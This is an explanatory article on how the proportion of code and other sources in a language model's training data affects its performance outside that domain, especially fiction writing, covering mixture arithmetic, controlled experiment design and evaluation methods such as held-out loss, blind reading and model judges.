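# How the Mix of Training Data Affects a Language Model in Unrelated Domains, from Code to Creative Writing

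## What a data mixture is and what changes when one share grows

A large language model learns from many kinds of text, such as web pages, program code, books, scientific papers, mathematics, and documents in many languages. A *data mixture* is the set of these sources together with the fraction of the training text that comes from each. Changing a source's share affects more than the subjects that source covers, because one model learns from all the sources and a training run has a limited length, so more text from one source usually means less from the others.

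Suppose a team raises the share of code in its training data because its customers want a better programming assistant. Some months later, users complain that the new model writes worse stories than the old one. The larger share of code could have caused this in more than one way, or the cause could be something else the team changed in the same period. To find out, we first need to know what the shares measure and what else changes when one of them grows.

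### Tokens, domains and training stages

Language models process text as *tokens*, units that are usually a word or part of a word. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next more probable. It adjusts the same weights whether the text is a sentence from a novel or a line of Python.

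A *domain* is a group of documents that developers treat as one source, such as code, books or French web text. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a mixture as a list of non-negative numbers, one for each domain, that add up to one. Each number, or share, is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that domain. Because the total is fixed, one share can rise only if another falls.

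Researchers commonly judge a mixture by *held-out loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the true next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 1 bit; at one quarter, it is 2 bits. Averaging the loss over many tokens from unseen novels gives a loss for fiction, and doing the same with unseen code gives a loss for code. A model with low loss on novels predicts novelists' sentences well, which is related to, but not the same as, writing a good story.

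Language models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its training data along with the model. The first stage, *pretraining*, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next, *continued pretraining*, still trains the model to predict the next token but changes the mixture. It uses 100 billion tokens that favour code, mathematics and question answering (a stage often called mid-training), then 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to teach the model to handle long documents. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a text but does not yet reliably behave as an assistant.

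*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. In Olmo 3 it has three steps. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on prompts paired with the desired answers. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* gives the model problems, typically in mathematics and coding, and rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

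Each of these stages has its own mixture. In fine-tuning, developers choose how many examples of each kind to include. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so developers choose the mix of tasks.

The mixture can also change during pretraining. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a small open model whose code share rose from 12 per cent in the first 8 trillion tokens to 15 per cent in the next 2 trillion and 24 per cent in the last 1.1 trillion. Code averaged about 14 per cent over the whole run, although none of the three phases used that share.

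Averages of this kind leave out the order of the data, and two models trained on exactly the same tokens in different orders can perform very differently. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on 26.25 billion tokens of general web text and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics, in both possible orders. With the mathematics last, the model solved 36.6 per cent of a set of school-level word problems. With the mathematics first, it solved 0.8 per cent. Putting the mathematics last also gave better results under two other training algorithms, though the gap was smaller. The design is extreme, since each stage held a single domain and real stages overlap.

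### What developers disclose

The newest detailed breakdown is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model built for coding and reasoning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives older figures for Meta's Llama 3, and the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) does so for an NVIDIA model.

| Model | Code | Other sources | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (2026) | 35.5% | English web 35.0%, science and technical text 23.9%, multilingual web 5.0%, other 0.7% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
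| Olmo 3 (2025) | 6.9% | Web pages 76.1%, scientific PDFs 13.6%, mathematical web pages 2.6%, arXiv papers 0.9%, Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 12%, then 15%, then 24% | Web 85%, then 75%, then 63%; mathematics 3%, then 10%, then 13% | Hugging Face |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 17% | General knowledge 50%, mathematics and reasoning 25%, multilingual 8% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
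| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 15% | English text 70%, multilingual text 15% | *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* |

Code typically makes up about 10 to 30 per cent of a general-purpose model's pretraining text, according to *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Olmo 3 falls below that range and Beam above it. Models meant mainly for programming can use much more code. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes one trained on equal amounts of text and code. Recent recipes also commonly reduce the share of web text late in training. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and synthetic web pages fall from about 49 per cent of the first 15 trillion tokens to about 38 per cent of the last 5 trillion.

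These percentages are only roughly comparable because teams define "code" differently, and two teams that report the same share of code may have given their models very different amounts of ordinary prose. Hugging Face counted notebooks, issue discussions and question-and-answer pages as code, which all contain a lot of English. Zhao and colleagues counted only *pure code*, standalone programs without surrounding explanation, and put *mixed code and text* in a separate domain. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), code makes up 14.6 per cent of the mixture, and roughly a third of that code is synthetic, including machine-written code reviews and questions with answers.

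Developers also rarely disclose their mixtures. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited 41 model releases and found that only three described their composition by domain fully enough to meet their criterion. None of the 27 "open-weight" releases, whose developers publish the model but little of what went into it, met it. These included Llama 3.1, whose four round percentages were not enough. The laboratories behind the leading closed models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish their mixtures at all. An outsider who attributes a change in one of those models' prose to its share of code is therefore guessing both the share and its effect.

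### The arithmetic of a larger share

Return to the team that wanted more code. Say its training run is 1 trillion tokens long, and it raises code from 15 to 40 per cent while letting every other source shrink in proportion. The other sources together fall from 85 to 60 per cent of the run, so the new share of each is its old share multiplied by 60/85, or about 0.71. For an illustrative mixture the result looks like this:

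| Source | Share before | Share after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 15% | 40% | 150 billion | 400 billion |
| Web text | 60% | 42.4% | 600 billion | 424 billion |
| Books | 5% | 3.5% | 50 billion | 35 billion |
| Everything else | 20% | 14.1% | 200 billion | 141 billion |

The number of book tokens has fallen by 15 billion, or nearly 30 per cent, although nobody decided to cut books. The team's change log would list only the increase in code.

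The team shrank all the other text in proportion, but it had other options. It could have taken all 250 billion extra code tokens out of web text and left books alone, which would have cut web text by over 40 per cent. It could also have kept all 850 billion tokens of other text and reached 40 per cent code by extending the run to about 1.42 trillion tokens, with a proportional increase in computing. "We raised code to 40 per cent" is therefore an incomplete description of an experiment, and the effect on stories may depend on which text was cut to make room.

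The amount of fiction in a data mixture can fall without changing the published shares. The breakdowns for Beam, Olmo 3, SmolLM3, Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 340B have no category for fiction, or even for books, so any fiction in the training data is counted under broader categories, chiefly the web. Meta's developers used a classifier to reduce the kinds of web page they considered over-represented, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives arts and entertainment as its example. Such a cut could affect a model's stories more than a change of a few percentage points in code, even if the top-level shares stayed the same.

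### Declared share and effective share

Developers often *mask* some tokens, which means that the model reads them as context but its predictions of them do not count towards the loss. Li and colleagues measured how much this can change a mixture. They sampled 15 billion tokens of general web text and 15 billion of mathematics, a nominal ratio of 1 to 1. Each mathematics record was a question followed by an answer, and only the answer counted towards the loss. They also ignored the first 100 predictions after each document boundary, which removes a larger share of a short record than of a long one. Among the tokens that counted, 56.4 per cent were web text and 43.6 per cent were mathematics. In a nominal 7 to 1 mixture, the share of mathematics fell from 12.5 per cent to 9.9 per cent.

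Plain documents with no masking would keep their declared shares, so the problem arises mainly where developers mix in questions and answers or other structured examples. Masking is common in fine-tuning. Hugging Face, for example, computed no loss on the user's messages in its training conversations.

Developers can also weight errors in one domain more heavily than errors in another. Li and colleagues held the 7 to 1 mixture fixed and doubled the weight of mathematics errors. Accuracy on the word problems rose from 27.7 to 38.6 per cent, and accuracy on a broad test of knowledge rose slightly, from 31.4 to 32.3 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run of a small model, so the second gain is uncertain. The first is large, and it required no additional mathematics data. A source's influence on the model therefore depends on how heavily its errors are weighted as well as on how much of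 it the model reads.

### Small sources and repetition

The 35 billion book tokens in the example need not be 35 billion different tokens. If a source is small, the training run goes through it more than once. The number of passes follows from a short formula, which Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, use as the basis of their analysis:

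**passes over a source = its share × total training tokens ÷ size of the source**

Code made up 35.47% of Beam's 23.8-trillion-token training run. The code collection held 3.647 trillion unique tokens, so the run went through it 2.32 times. Multilingual web text got only 0.71 of a pass, so part of that collection went unused. Olmo 3 went through its code about three times and its mathematical web pages about four and a half times. Its developers capped every domain at roughly four to seven passes.

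Repeating the same documents eventually stops helping, because the model starts to memorise them and its loss on unseen text from the same domain goes up. An older rule of thumb set the safe limit at about four passes, but it came from experiments that repeated the entire training set. Sedova and colleagues ran more than 2,000 training runs in which a scarce source, such as a limited stock of German text, was mixed into a large supply of fresh English. In these runs the best number of passes reached 15 to 20, because the fresh text keeps the model learning and delays memorisation. The models were small, with at most 805 million parameters, and the best number of passes fell as model size increased, so 20 is not a safe default for a large model.

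For the team with the missing book tokens, the effect of the cut depends on the size of the book collection. If the team has 25 billion tokens of books, the cut reduced training from two passes over the collection to 1.4, and the model could still see nearly all of it once. If the team has 200 billion, the model went from seeing a quarter of the collection to seeing less than a fifth, and it missed 15 billion tokens that it would otherwise have seen. The share fell by the same amount in both cases, but the second loss is probably more serious because a model generally learns more from seeing a text for the first time than from seeing it again.

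### Three explanations for the same decline

"Code made the stories worse" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The simplest explanation is *displacement*, meaning that code took the place of text from which the model would have learned to write. If so, any other data equally unhelpful for learning to write fiction would have done the same harm, and restoring the lost text should repair it.

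A stronger claim is that the added data itself changed the model, apart from the effect of losing the data it replaced. Code might teach the model something that improves its prose, which researchers call *transfer*, or it might make its prose worse, which they call *interference*. If there is interference, the model's stories should get worse even when code is added without removing any ordinary text.

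Many experiments cannot separate these two effects. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, removed pure code from a mixture of about 10 trillion tokens and scaled up the other domains to fill the gap. They correctly describe the result as a substitution effect under a fixed budget, because the model without code was also trained on more of everything else. This combined effect matters most to a team that cannot train for longer, but it does not establish that code itself is harmful.

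The remaining explanation is that *later training* is the cause. A company that wants a model that programs better will often raise the share of code in pretraining and also spend more on post-training for coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards answers that a program can check, and the quality of a story can't be checked that way. The model's stories might therefore get worse during post-training, in which case changing the pretraining mixture would be expensive and wouldn't fix the problem.

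Beam shows how these causes can occur together. It was trained on an unusually high share of code, and it also went through four weeks of reinforcement learning, with more than 100 million attempts at tasks that included software engineering, competitive programming and mathematics. If a reader found its fiction flatter than Olmo 3's, comparing only the finished models would not show which difference was responsible. Comparing the two base models would remove the effect of post-training, but it would not separate displacement from interference, or either of them from the other differences between the two pretraining runs.

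## Designing a test that isolates the effect of one domain

The surest way to find out whether a larger share of code worsens a model's stories is to train several models that differ only in the code in their training data, and then compare their fiction. The designer has to state the causal claim, choose a comparison that can support it, define the domain being varied, and keep everything else the same. The designer then chooses measures of performance in the domain that might get worse, and repeats the comparison with several random seeds and model sizes.

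### The claim and the comparison

The team that raised its code share could be asking either of two questions. The practical question is whether a model limited to 1 trillion training tokens will write worse stories when 40 per cent of those tokens are code. The other is whether training on code itself damages a model's prose, even if the model trains on as much ordinary text as before.

A *fixed-budget test*, in which every model trains on the same total number of tokens, answers the practical question. Its result combines the displacement of other text with any effect of the code itself. To isolate the effect of the code, researchers can use a *fixed-text test*, in which every model trains on the same ordinary text and some also train on code. Worse fiction from the models trained on code would be evidence of interference, and better fiction would be evidence of transfer.

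Suppose the team trains four small models and measures their loss on unseen novels, where lower is better. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Run | Ordinary text | Code | Total tokens | Loss on novels (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | none | 100 billion | 0.900 |
| B | 60 billion | 40 billion | 100 billion | 0.915 |
| C | 100 billion | 67 billion | 167 billion | 0.900 |
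| D | 60 billion | none | 60 billion | 0.915 |

Comparing runs A and B is a fixed-budget test, and code appears harmful. Comparing A and C is a fixed-text test, and the harm disappears, although C has the same 40 per cent share of code as B. B therefore does worse because it has 40 billion fewer tokens of text. Run D supports this, because it uses the same text as B with no code and does exactly as badly. D also needs the least compute, so a team without enough compute for C can compare B with D instead, which is a fixed-text test with less text.

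In this example the team has no reason to think that code damages prose, but raising the share of code within a fixed budget would still weaken the model's fiction by displacing text that helps it. The team could avoid this loss by training for longer, or reduce it by cutting the text that contributes least to fiction.

A fixed-text test measures only a net effect, so a result of zero could mean that transfer and interference cancelled out. Run C also trained for two-thirds longer than run A, so if C had predicted novels better, the extra training might have been the reason, whatever the extra tokens contained. The team could check by adding 67 billion tokens of something else, such as mathematics, and seeing whether that helped as much.

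Some researchers call the fixed-budget design "competitive" and the fixed-text design "additive". An early abstract of one well-known experiment on code swaps the two definitions, so readers should check the methods section to see which quantity stayed constant.

### What counts as code

Developers count different things as "code", which can make the results of a test misleading, as well as comparisons of published shares. The Stack v2, a public collection that many developers use for code, consists mostly of program files but also contains issue discussions, notebooks and documentation, as *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) points out. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), "source code" includes web pages that contain code, and synthetic material such as code summaries and educational explanations. The largest code source in the first training phase of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation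 Model for German and English* is a set of web pages, including tutorials and blog posts, with the prose around the code left in. The developers used about 428 billion tokens of these pages three times.

A test that adds this kind of "code" also adds a lot of explanatory prose, so if the model's stories improve, the prose might be the cause.

The definition of code can change the result even when the share of data labelled as code stays the same. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained small models entirely on code, 200 billion tokens each, and varied what counted as code. When they replaced 15 per cent of the program files with issue discussions, question-and-answer threads and notebooks, language reasoning scores rose by 6.3 per cent and coding scores fell by 9.4 per cent. Replacing 20 per cent with markup such as HTML and Markdown also raised reasoning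 scores and lowered coding scores. A safer design puts pure code and mixed code and text in separate domains, as Zhao and colleagues did, and tests each one.

### What fills the gap, and what else must stay fixed

In a fixed-budget test, an experimenter who removes code has to replace it with other data. Aryabumi and colleagues used a general text collection from which they had removed GitHub and StackExchange. If they had used novels, the model without code might have written better stories mainly because of the novels. The experimenter should therefore name both kinds of data in the claim, as in "replacing general web text with program files worsens fiction".

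The same problem arises when a team repeats data. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, tested whether repeating a small mathematics collection affects a model outside mathematics. If the collection equals 2.5 per cent of the run, going through it four times instead of once raises mathematics to 10 per cent and cuts web text from 97.5 to 90 per cent. A worse result on news articles might then come from the lost web text. They therefore fixed the share of mathematics and varied how much of it was unique. At a 10 per cent share, for example, the model can make one pass over a collection that fills the share, two passes over half of it, or four over a quarter. With the share fixed, repetition had little effect on loss for news and scientific papers.

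The models should also share an architecture, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), filters, loss weights and data order. Data order alone can outweigh the effect under study, as it did in the two-stage experiment with web text and mathematics.

Comparisons between finished models from different companies meet almost none of these conditions. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how well 80 base models predict newly published text. Qwen3-8B predicts Python better than Llama 3.1 8B but English fiction worse. This pattern is consistent with code harming fiction, but the two models differ in so many ways, including their data, tokenizers and developers, that the comparison can't isolate the effect of code. As a counterexample, RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, a slightly smaller model with a different architecture, predicts both Python and fiction better than Llama 3.1 8B.

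Comparing more models makes a chance pattern less likely, but it does not isolate the effect of one domain. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) related the design of 92 open models to their benchmark scores and found that models trained on a lot of code tended to do worse on language tasks. They caution that existing models combine many design decisions and that causal claims need experiments. They then trained 460-million-parameter models on different shares of code, and the results largely agreed with the pattern. Such correlations are useful for deciding which experiments to run.

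### Measuring fiction

Standard benchmarks would probably miss a decline in prose quality. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method the Allen Institute for AI used to choose data mixtures for Olmo 3. Its 52 test tasks cover mathematics, code and commonsense questions. A model could do well on all of them and still write wooden dialogue.

**Held-out loss on fiction** is the direct measure that takes the fewest resources. Loss per token is misleading when models have different tokenizers, because splitting text into smaller pieces makes each one easier to predict. Researchers therefore divide the total loss by the text's length in bytes, the units in which computers store text, with one byte for an ordinary English letter.

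**bits per byte = total loss on the text, in bits ÷ length of the text in bytes**

One model might split a 1,000-byte passage into 200 tokens with an average loss of 4 bits, while another splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 3.2 bits. The second model has a lower loss per token, but the total loss is 800 bits for both, or 0.8 bits per byte.

Tan and colleagues used 500 samples of fiction published shortly before the test, so the models were probably not trained on them. They report the compressed size as a percentage of the text's original size, and multiplying that percentage by 0.08 gives bits per byte. Qwen3-8B scores 10.21 per cent on fiction, or 0.82 bits per byte, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 9.89 per cent, or 0.79.

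Loss is precise and repeatable, so it can reveal small changes. But it is an average over every token, and many tokens are easy to predict from grammar or the previous few words. A character who dies in one chapter and reappears in the next therefore raises the loss very little. Tan and colleagues also cut each sample to at most 3,584 tokens, which is too short to test the structure of a novel. Most importantly, the model only predicts existing text during the test, so loss doesn't directly measure how well it writes.

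**Blind reading** tests the stories themselves. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models write worse when a user reveals the instructions bit by bit, and its procedure would also suit a test of mixtures. Three annotators read the same 50 pairs of stories in random order, without knowing which model or condition had produced each story, and rated them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as craft, structure and originality. For a mixture test, the readers should ideally be editors or experienced fiction writers, and each pair should come from two models that differ only in the code they were trained on.

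Human annotation is expensive, and the annotators' scores varied widely. For craft, the average difference between the two conditions was 0.46 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.67. A panel of this size could easily miss a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points, which might be all that a modest change in the share of code produces.

**Model judges** are much cheaper. A language model reads two answers and picks the better one, and a tested model's *win rate* is the fraction of comparisons it wins. Aryabumi and colleagues used this method on 200 open-ended prompts. With 200 comparisons and no ties, the win rates of two equally good models will often differ by several points, and the 95 per cent range for either one is about 43 to 57 per cent. More prompts would narrow the range, but they wouldn't help if the judge often picks the worse answer.

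*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a model judge with human raters on 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. Neither the judge nor the raters were told who had written each story. The human raters found the two groups about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The judge gave every machine-written story a 5. In a mixture test all the stories are machine-written, so a judge that scored like this would find no difference between the models even if there were one. Asking it to choose between two stories avoids identical top scores, but its choices might still not match human ones. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a model judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.159 with those of human reviewers, where 1 would be perfect. Singh and colleagues found closer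 agreement, with model scores rising and falling with human ratings on every quality they measured. For originality, however, the model scores slightly favoured one condition while the human ratings leaned towards the other.

**Counts of linguistic features** include average sentence length, range of vocabulary and the number of repeated phrases. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* gives an example in which model-written plots reuse the same eight-word sequences, while the wording of human-written plots varies. Counts like these can show what changed in a model's prose, but they are a poor guide to whether it got worse. Tutone and colleagues tested seven automatic measures, and most of their correlations with human ratings fell between −0.2 and 0.2. One measure, designed specifically for creativity, had a correlation of 0.07 with human ratings of creativity.

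A sensible plan is to use loss and feature counts on every model and save blind reading for the few comparisons that the decision depends on. The team should also decide before training which result would count as harm, because with this many measures, at least one is likely to get worse by chance.

### Base models and assistants

A base model continues text, so if a user asks it for a story, it may add more instructions instead of writing the story. Suitable tests for a base model are held-out loss and continuations of story openings, with the same sampling settings for every model. An assistant should be tested on the kinds of requests users make. Its loss on novels is harder to interpret because post-training teaches it to give good answers, which may make it worse at predicting a novelist's next word but better at writing a story on request.

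To find out whether a pretraining mixture affects the finished assistant, the team should compare the two base models, give both identical post-training, and then compare them again.

### How post-training changes a writer and a judge

Post-training alone can change a model's prose considerably, and it could also change how models judge prose. If it makes a model both write and prefer more predictable stories, a model judge could give high scores to the flattened prose it is supposed to detect. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They followed each family from its base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and followed OLMo-2 further through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

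Each of the seven models wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts. To measure how predictable a story was, the experimenters gave it to the base model of the other family and recorded that model's average loss per token. A low loss means the prose is predictable. This measure differs from held-out loss on fiction, which measures how well a model predicts human writing.

| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2, change from base | Zephyr, change from base |
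|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| Preference training | −7.0% | −24.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | −7.7% | no such stage |

By this measure, nearly all of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages added nothing. A team that saw flatter stories only in its finished assistant would have good reason to check its fine-tuning data before blaming the code in its pretraining data.

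Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably answer questions, so the experimenters showed each judge two stories labelled A and B, followed by an unfinished sentence about which was better, and recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They repeated this with the stories in the opposite order and averaged the two results. They also checked that each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. All seven passed when the question was which text was "better".

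Training hardly changed the judges' taste for predictable stories. After allowing for length, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts, and the data are consistent with a shift of up to about 5 points for pairs that differed most in predictability.

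Length and display order mattered more. Asked which story was more "creative", the trained judges in both families favoured longer stories more strongly than their base models did. Asked which was "better", Zephyr's trained judges again leaned further towards longer stories than their base model, but OLMo-2's leaned further towards shorter ones. Under "creative", swapping the order of the two stories changed the OLMo-2 base model's choice by 15 percentage points on average, and the final model's by 37. For Zephyr, the change was 15 points for the base model and 21 for the final model.

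Asking trained judges which text was more creative also proved unreliable. Both base models chose an intact story over its scrambled copy when asked this question, but all five trained judges failed the check. Zephyr's fine-tuned model chose the scrambled text 87 per cent of the time.

The main experiment could not fully separate a preference for predictable stories from a preference for stories from a particular training stage, because the two stories in each pair always came from different stages. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to fix this by using a single model to generate stories that differed only in predictability. More random word choices made the stories less predictable but also broke some of them, and selecting naturally unpredictable stories had a similar problem. The two experimenters read eight pairs blind and preferred the more predictable story in six, so predictability is a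 poor stand-in for bad writing.

The study is small. It covers two model families at one size, uses very short stories that sometimes stop mid-sentence, and has no human ratings in the main experiment. No judge read stories by its own family, so the results don't rule out that judges favour those stories. The precautions the results suggest are still easy to take. A team that uses a model judge should ask which story is "better", show each pair in both orders, compare stories of similar length, and include some scrambled stories to check that the judge's choices depend on the text.

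### Seeds, shares and sizes

Two training runs on the same mixture with different random seeds give slightly different models, because the seed sets the starting weights and often the order of the documents. In the invented table, run B's loss was 0.015 higher than run A's. That gap would mean little if repeats of run A with new seeds ranged from 0.890 to 0.910, but it would almost certainly be real if they ranged from 0.899 to 0.901. Three seeds per mixture give a rough idea of the spread.

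It also helps to test several shares of the domain, as Aryabumi and colleagues did by training models with 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent code. A steady change across several shares is less likely to be noise than a gap between two models, and testing more shares can reveal a threshold that two would miss.

An effect found in a small model may shrink, grow or disappear in a large one. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues compared small models with models of 1 billion parameters trained on the same mixtures. When the small models had at least 15 million parameters, the mixtures ranked in much the same order as in the large models, with a rank correlation above 0.89. With 1 million parameters, the correlation fell to 0.73. Those rankings concern mathematics, code and commonsense questions, and a model that small can hardly write a story, so a test of fiction probably needs larger models.

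Training several mixtures with multiple seeds takes a lot of compute. Aryabumi and colleagues needed 4,736 chip-hours to train a 470-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, and 13,824 for one with 2.8 billion parameters. Four mixtures with three seeds each would take about 57,000 chip-hours at the smaller size and 166,000 at the larger. A team with less compute could run all the seeds at the smaller size and repeat only the decisive comparison at the larger one.

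## Choosing the share of code

Researchers have trained language models with shares of code from zero to 100 per cent and tested them on tasks unrelated to programming. A moderate share of code often left scores on reasoning tests in ordinary language unchanged or slightly better. Recall of facts tended to get worse as the share rose, and models trained on more code were usually a little worse at choosing how an everyday scene would continue. None of the experiments measured fiction, so they provide only indirect evidence about the case of the team that raised code from 15 to 40 per cent and then received complaints about its model's stories.

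### The early belief that code improves reasoning

In 2022 and 2023, many researchers came to believe that training on code made language models better at reasoning in general. Some of the evidence came from comparing finished models, such as successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which differed in more than the code in their training data. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared PanGu, a Chinese language model with 2.6 billion parameters and no code in its training data, with a near-copy trained for the purpose on a similar 100 gigabytes of text plus 50 gigabytes of Python.

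The model with code did better on all four general reasoning tests. It scored 36.1 per cent against 32.2 on analogies, 40.9 against 36.4 on logic, 28.7 against 27.0 on law, and 46.1 against 45.9 on science. On three of the four it also beat a text-only PanGu with 13 billion parameters.

These gains are weak evidence for an effect of code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the model given code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only model on about 26.5 billion, so longer training could explain the difference. The two models also had different tokenizers and slightly different training settings. The gain in logic may even be just one more correct answer, because every logic score that Ma and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/22, which suggests a test with 22 questions.

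The Allen Institute for AI also tried shares of 0, 5 and 15 per cent code while preparing Dolma, its open training corpus, and reported better reasoning with code. Those shares are too low to show what happens at 40 per cent.

### Reasoning and factual recall

Aryabumi and colleagues trained models on data that ranged from no code to all code, with text making up the rest. Each model had 470 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. The researchers averaged scores on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language, such as reading comprehension and commonsense questions, and measured factual knowledge with two sets of trivia-style questions.

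Reasoning was best at 25 per cent code, where the score was 3.4 per cent higher than with no code. (These are relative changes, so a score of 50 would become 51.7.) It held up until 75 per cent and then fell quickly, ending 18.3 per cent lower in the model trained on code alone. Knowledge fell from the start, by 3.4 per cent at 25 per cent code, 31 per cent at 75 and 86 per cent at 100, probably because the code replaced text that contained the facts being tested.

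The larger gains the paper is known for, 8.2 per cent in reasoning and 4.2 per cent in knowledge, come from a different experiment, in which the share of code changed during training. Each model trained on 400 billion tokens and then on a final 40 billion tokens of higher-quality data, 20 per cent of which was code.

| Training before the final stage | Code before the final stage | Reasoning, before → after final stage | Knowledge, before → after final stage |
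|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0% | 49.0 → 54.1 | 9.5 → 11.1 |
| Half code throughout | 50% | 51.8 → 53.2 | 8.1 → 11.1 |
| Half code, then 10% code | 30% | 53.0 → 54.9 | 9.9 → 10.9 |
| All code, then 10% code | 55% | 53.3 → 52.1 | 9.5 → 10.3 |

The headline figures compare the third row with the first, before the final stage. The model in the third row was trained on 120 billion fewer tokens of text than the text-only model, yet it scored higher on reasoning and only 0.4 points higher on knowledge. On these tests, code more than made up for the text it replaced, at least when most of the code came early in training.

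During the final stage, the lead in reasoning shrank from 4.0 points to 0.8, and the text-only model moved slightly ahead in knowledge. By then the text-only model had trained on 8 billion tokens of code, less than 2 per cent of its total. Aryabumi and colleagues give one score per recipe and no range across seeds, so the remaining gaps could be noise.

This recovery can't all be attributed to the 8 billion tokens of code, since the final stage also contained better text, mathematics and examples of instructions. However, a separate comparison tested two final stages that both started from the model in the third row. The one without code did not improve reasoning, while the one with 20 per cent code improved it by 3.6 per cent. A team that wants some benefit from code without giving up much text could therefore save its code for the end of training.

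The experimenters repeated the recipes at 2.8 billion parameters. As before, the two models that switched to mostly text beat the one that used half code throughout, by 6 to 7 per cent on language tasks. That result supports reducing the share of code later in pretraining, but it is little evidence of whether a model of this size benefits from code at all, because all three models used a lot of it.

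### Why the open-ended prompts do not test fiction

Aryabumi and colleagues also report that code improved open-ended writing by 6.6 per cent. This figure is the percentage of comparisons that a model trained on code won against the text-only model, minus the percentage it lost. With 200 prompts, that is about 13 more wins than losses, which could easily be chance. After the final training stage, the best recipe won 37.7 per cent of its comparisons with the text-only model and lost 33.7 per cent, or only eight more wins than losses.

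The experimenters chose the prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, to represent general requests that do not involve code. They do not say how many, if any, asked for a story. They told the judge, a language model called Command R+, to look for correct reasoning, an answer to the request, factual accuracy, and fluent, grammatical language. None of these criteria covers voice, character or surprise, so a dull story with no mistakes could meet all four and beat an original one.

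One of the 11 reasoning tests, StoryCloze, is somewhat closer to fiction because the model must choose the right ending for a very short story. But its result isn't visible in the average, and recognising a sensible ending is much easier than writing a good one.

### Adding code without removing text

In all of the experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues, more code meant less text. Petty and colleagues ran two tests, using models of 374 million parameters and five random seeds per mixture. In the fixed-budget test, each model trained on 132 billion tokens, of which 0 to 90 per cent were code. In the fixed-text test, every model trained on the same 132 billion tokens of web text, and some also trained on up to 132 billion tokens of code.

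For each task, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code. The table gives the slope of that line as the predicted change in accuracy, in percentage points, when code goes from 0 to 100 per cent. The fixed-text runs stopped at 50 per cent code, so their predicted change within the tested range is half the figure shown.

| Task | Fixed budget | Fixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Converting sentences with unfamiliar structures into a logical notation | +14.7 | +16.5 |
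| Five-digit arithmetic | +12.1 | +39.7 |
| Rewriting active sentences as passive ones | −41.6 | −26.3 |
| Identifying the meaning that related words share | −9.3 | −4.9 |
| General knowledge | −8.4 | −9.7 |
| Reasoning about imaginary situations | −4.7 | −6.2 |
| Deciding whether an indirect reply means yes or no | −1.3 | +0.6 |

Code helped when the answer was a formula or a number. It made models worse at tasks that depend on syntax, word formation or knowledge of the world, and most of those losses remained in the fixed-text test, where displaced text can't be the cause. The world-knowledge task is an exception, because its changes are tiny and go in opposite directions.

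Longer training could still be responsible for part of the decline, so the experimenters trained more models on text alone, for as many tokens as the models with code. On the active-to-passive task, these also got worse with longer training, with a slope of −19.3 points. At the longest training length, however, the fitted lines still give about 82 per cent accuracy for text alone, compared with 64 per cent for half text and half code. This is the best evidence of interference in any of these experiments, though the test was narrow. The experimenters fine-tuned every model on artificial sentences about vultures and walruses, and marked an answer wrong if even one token differed from the expected answer.

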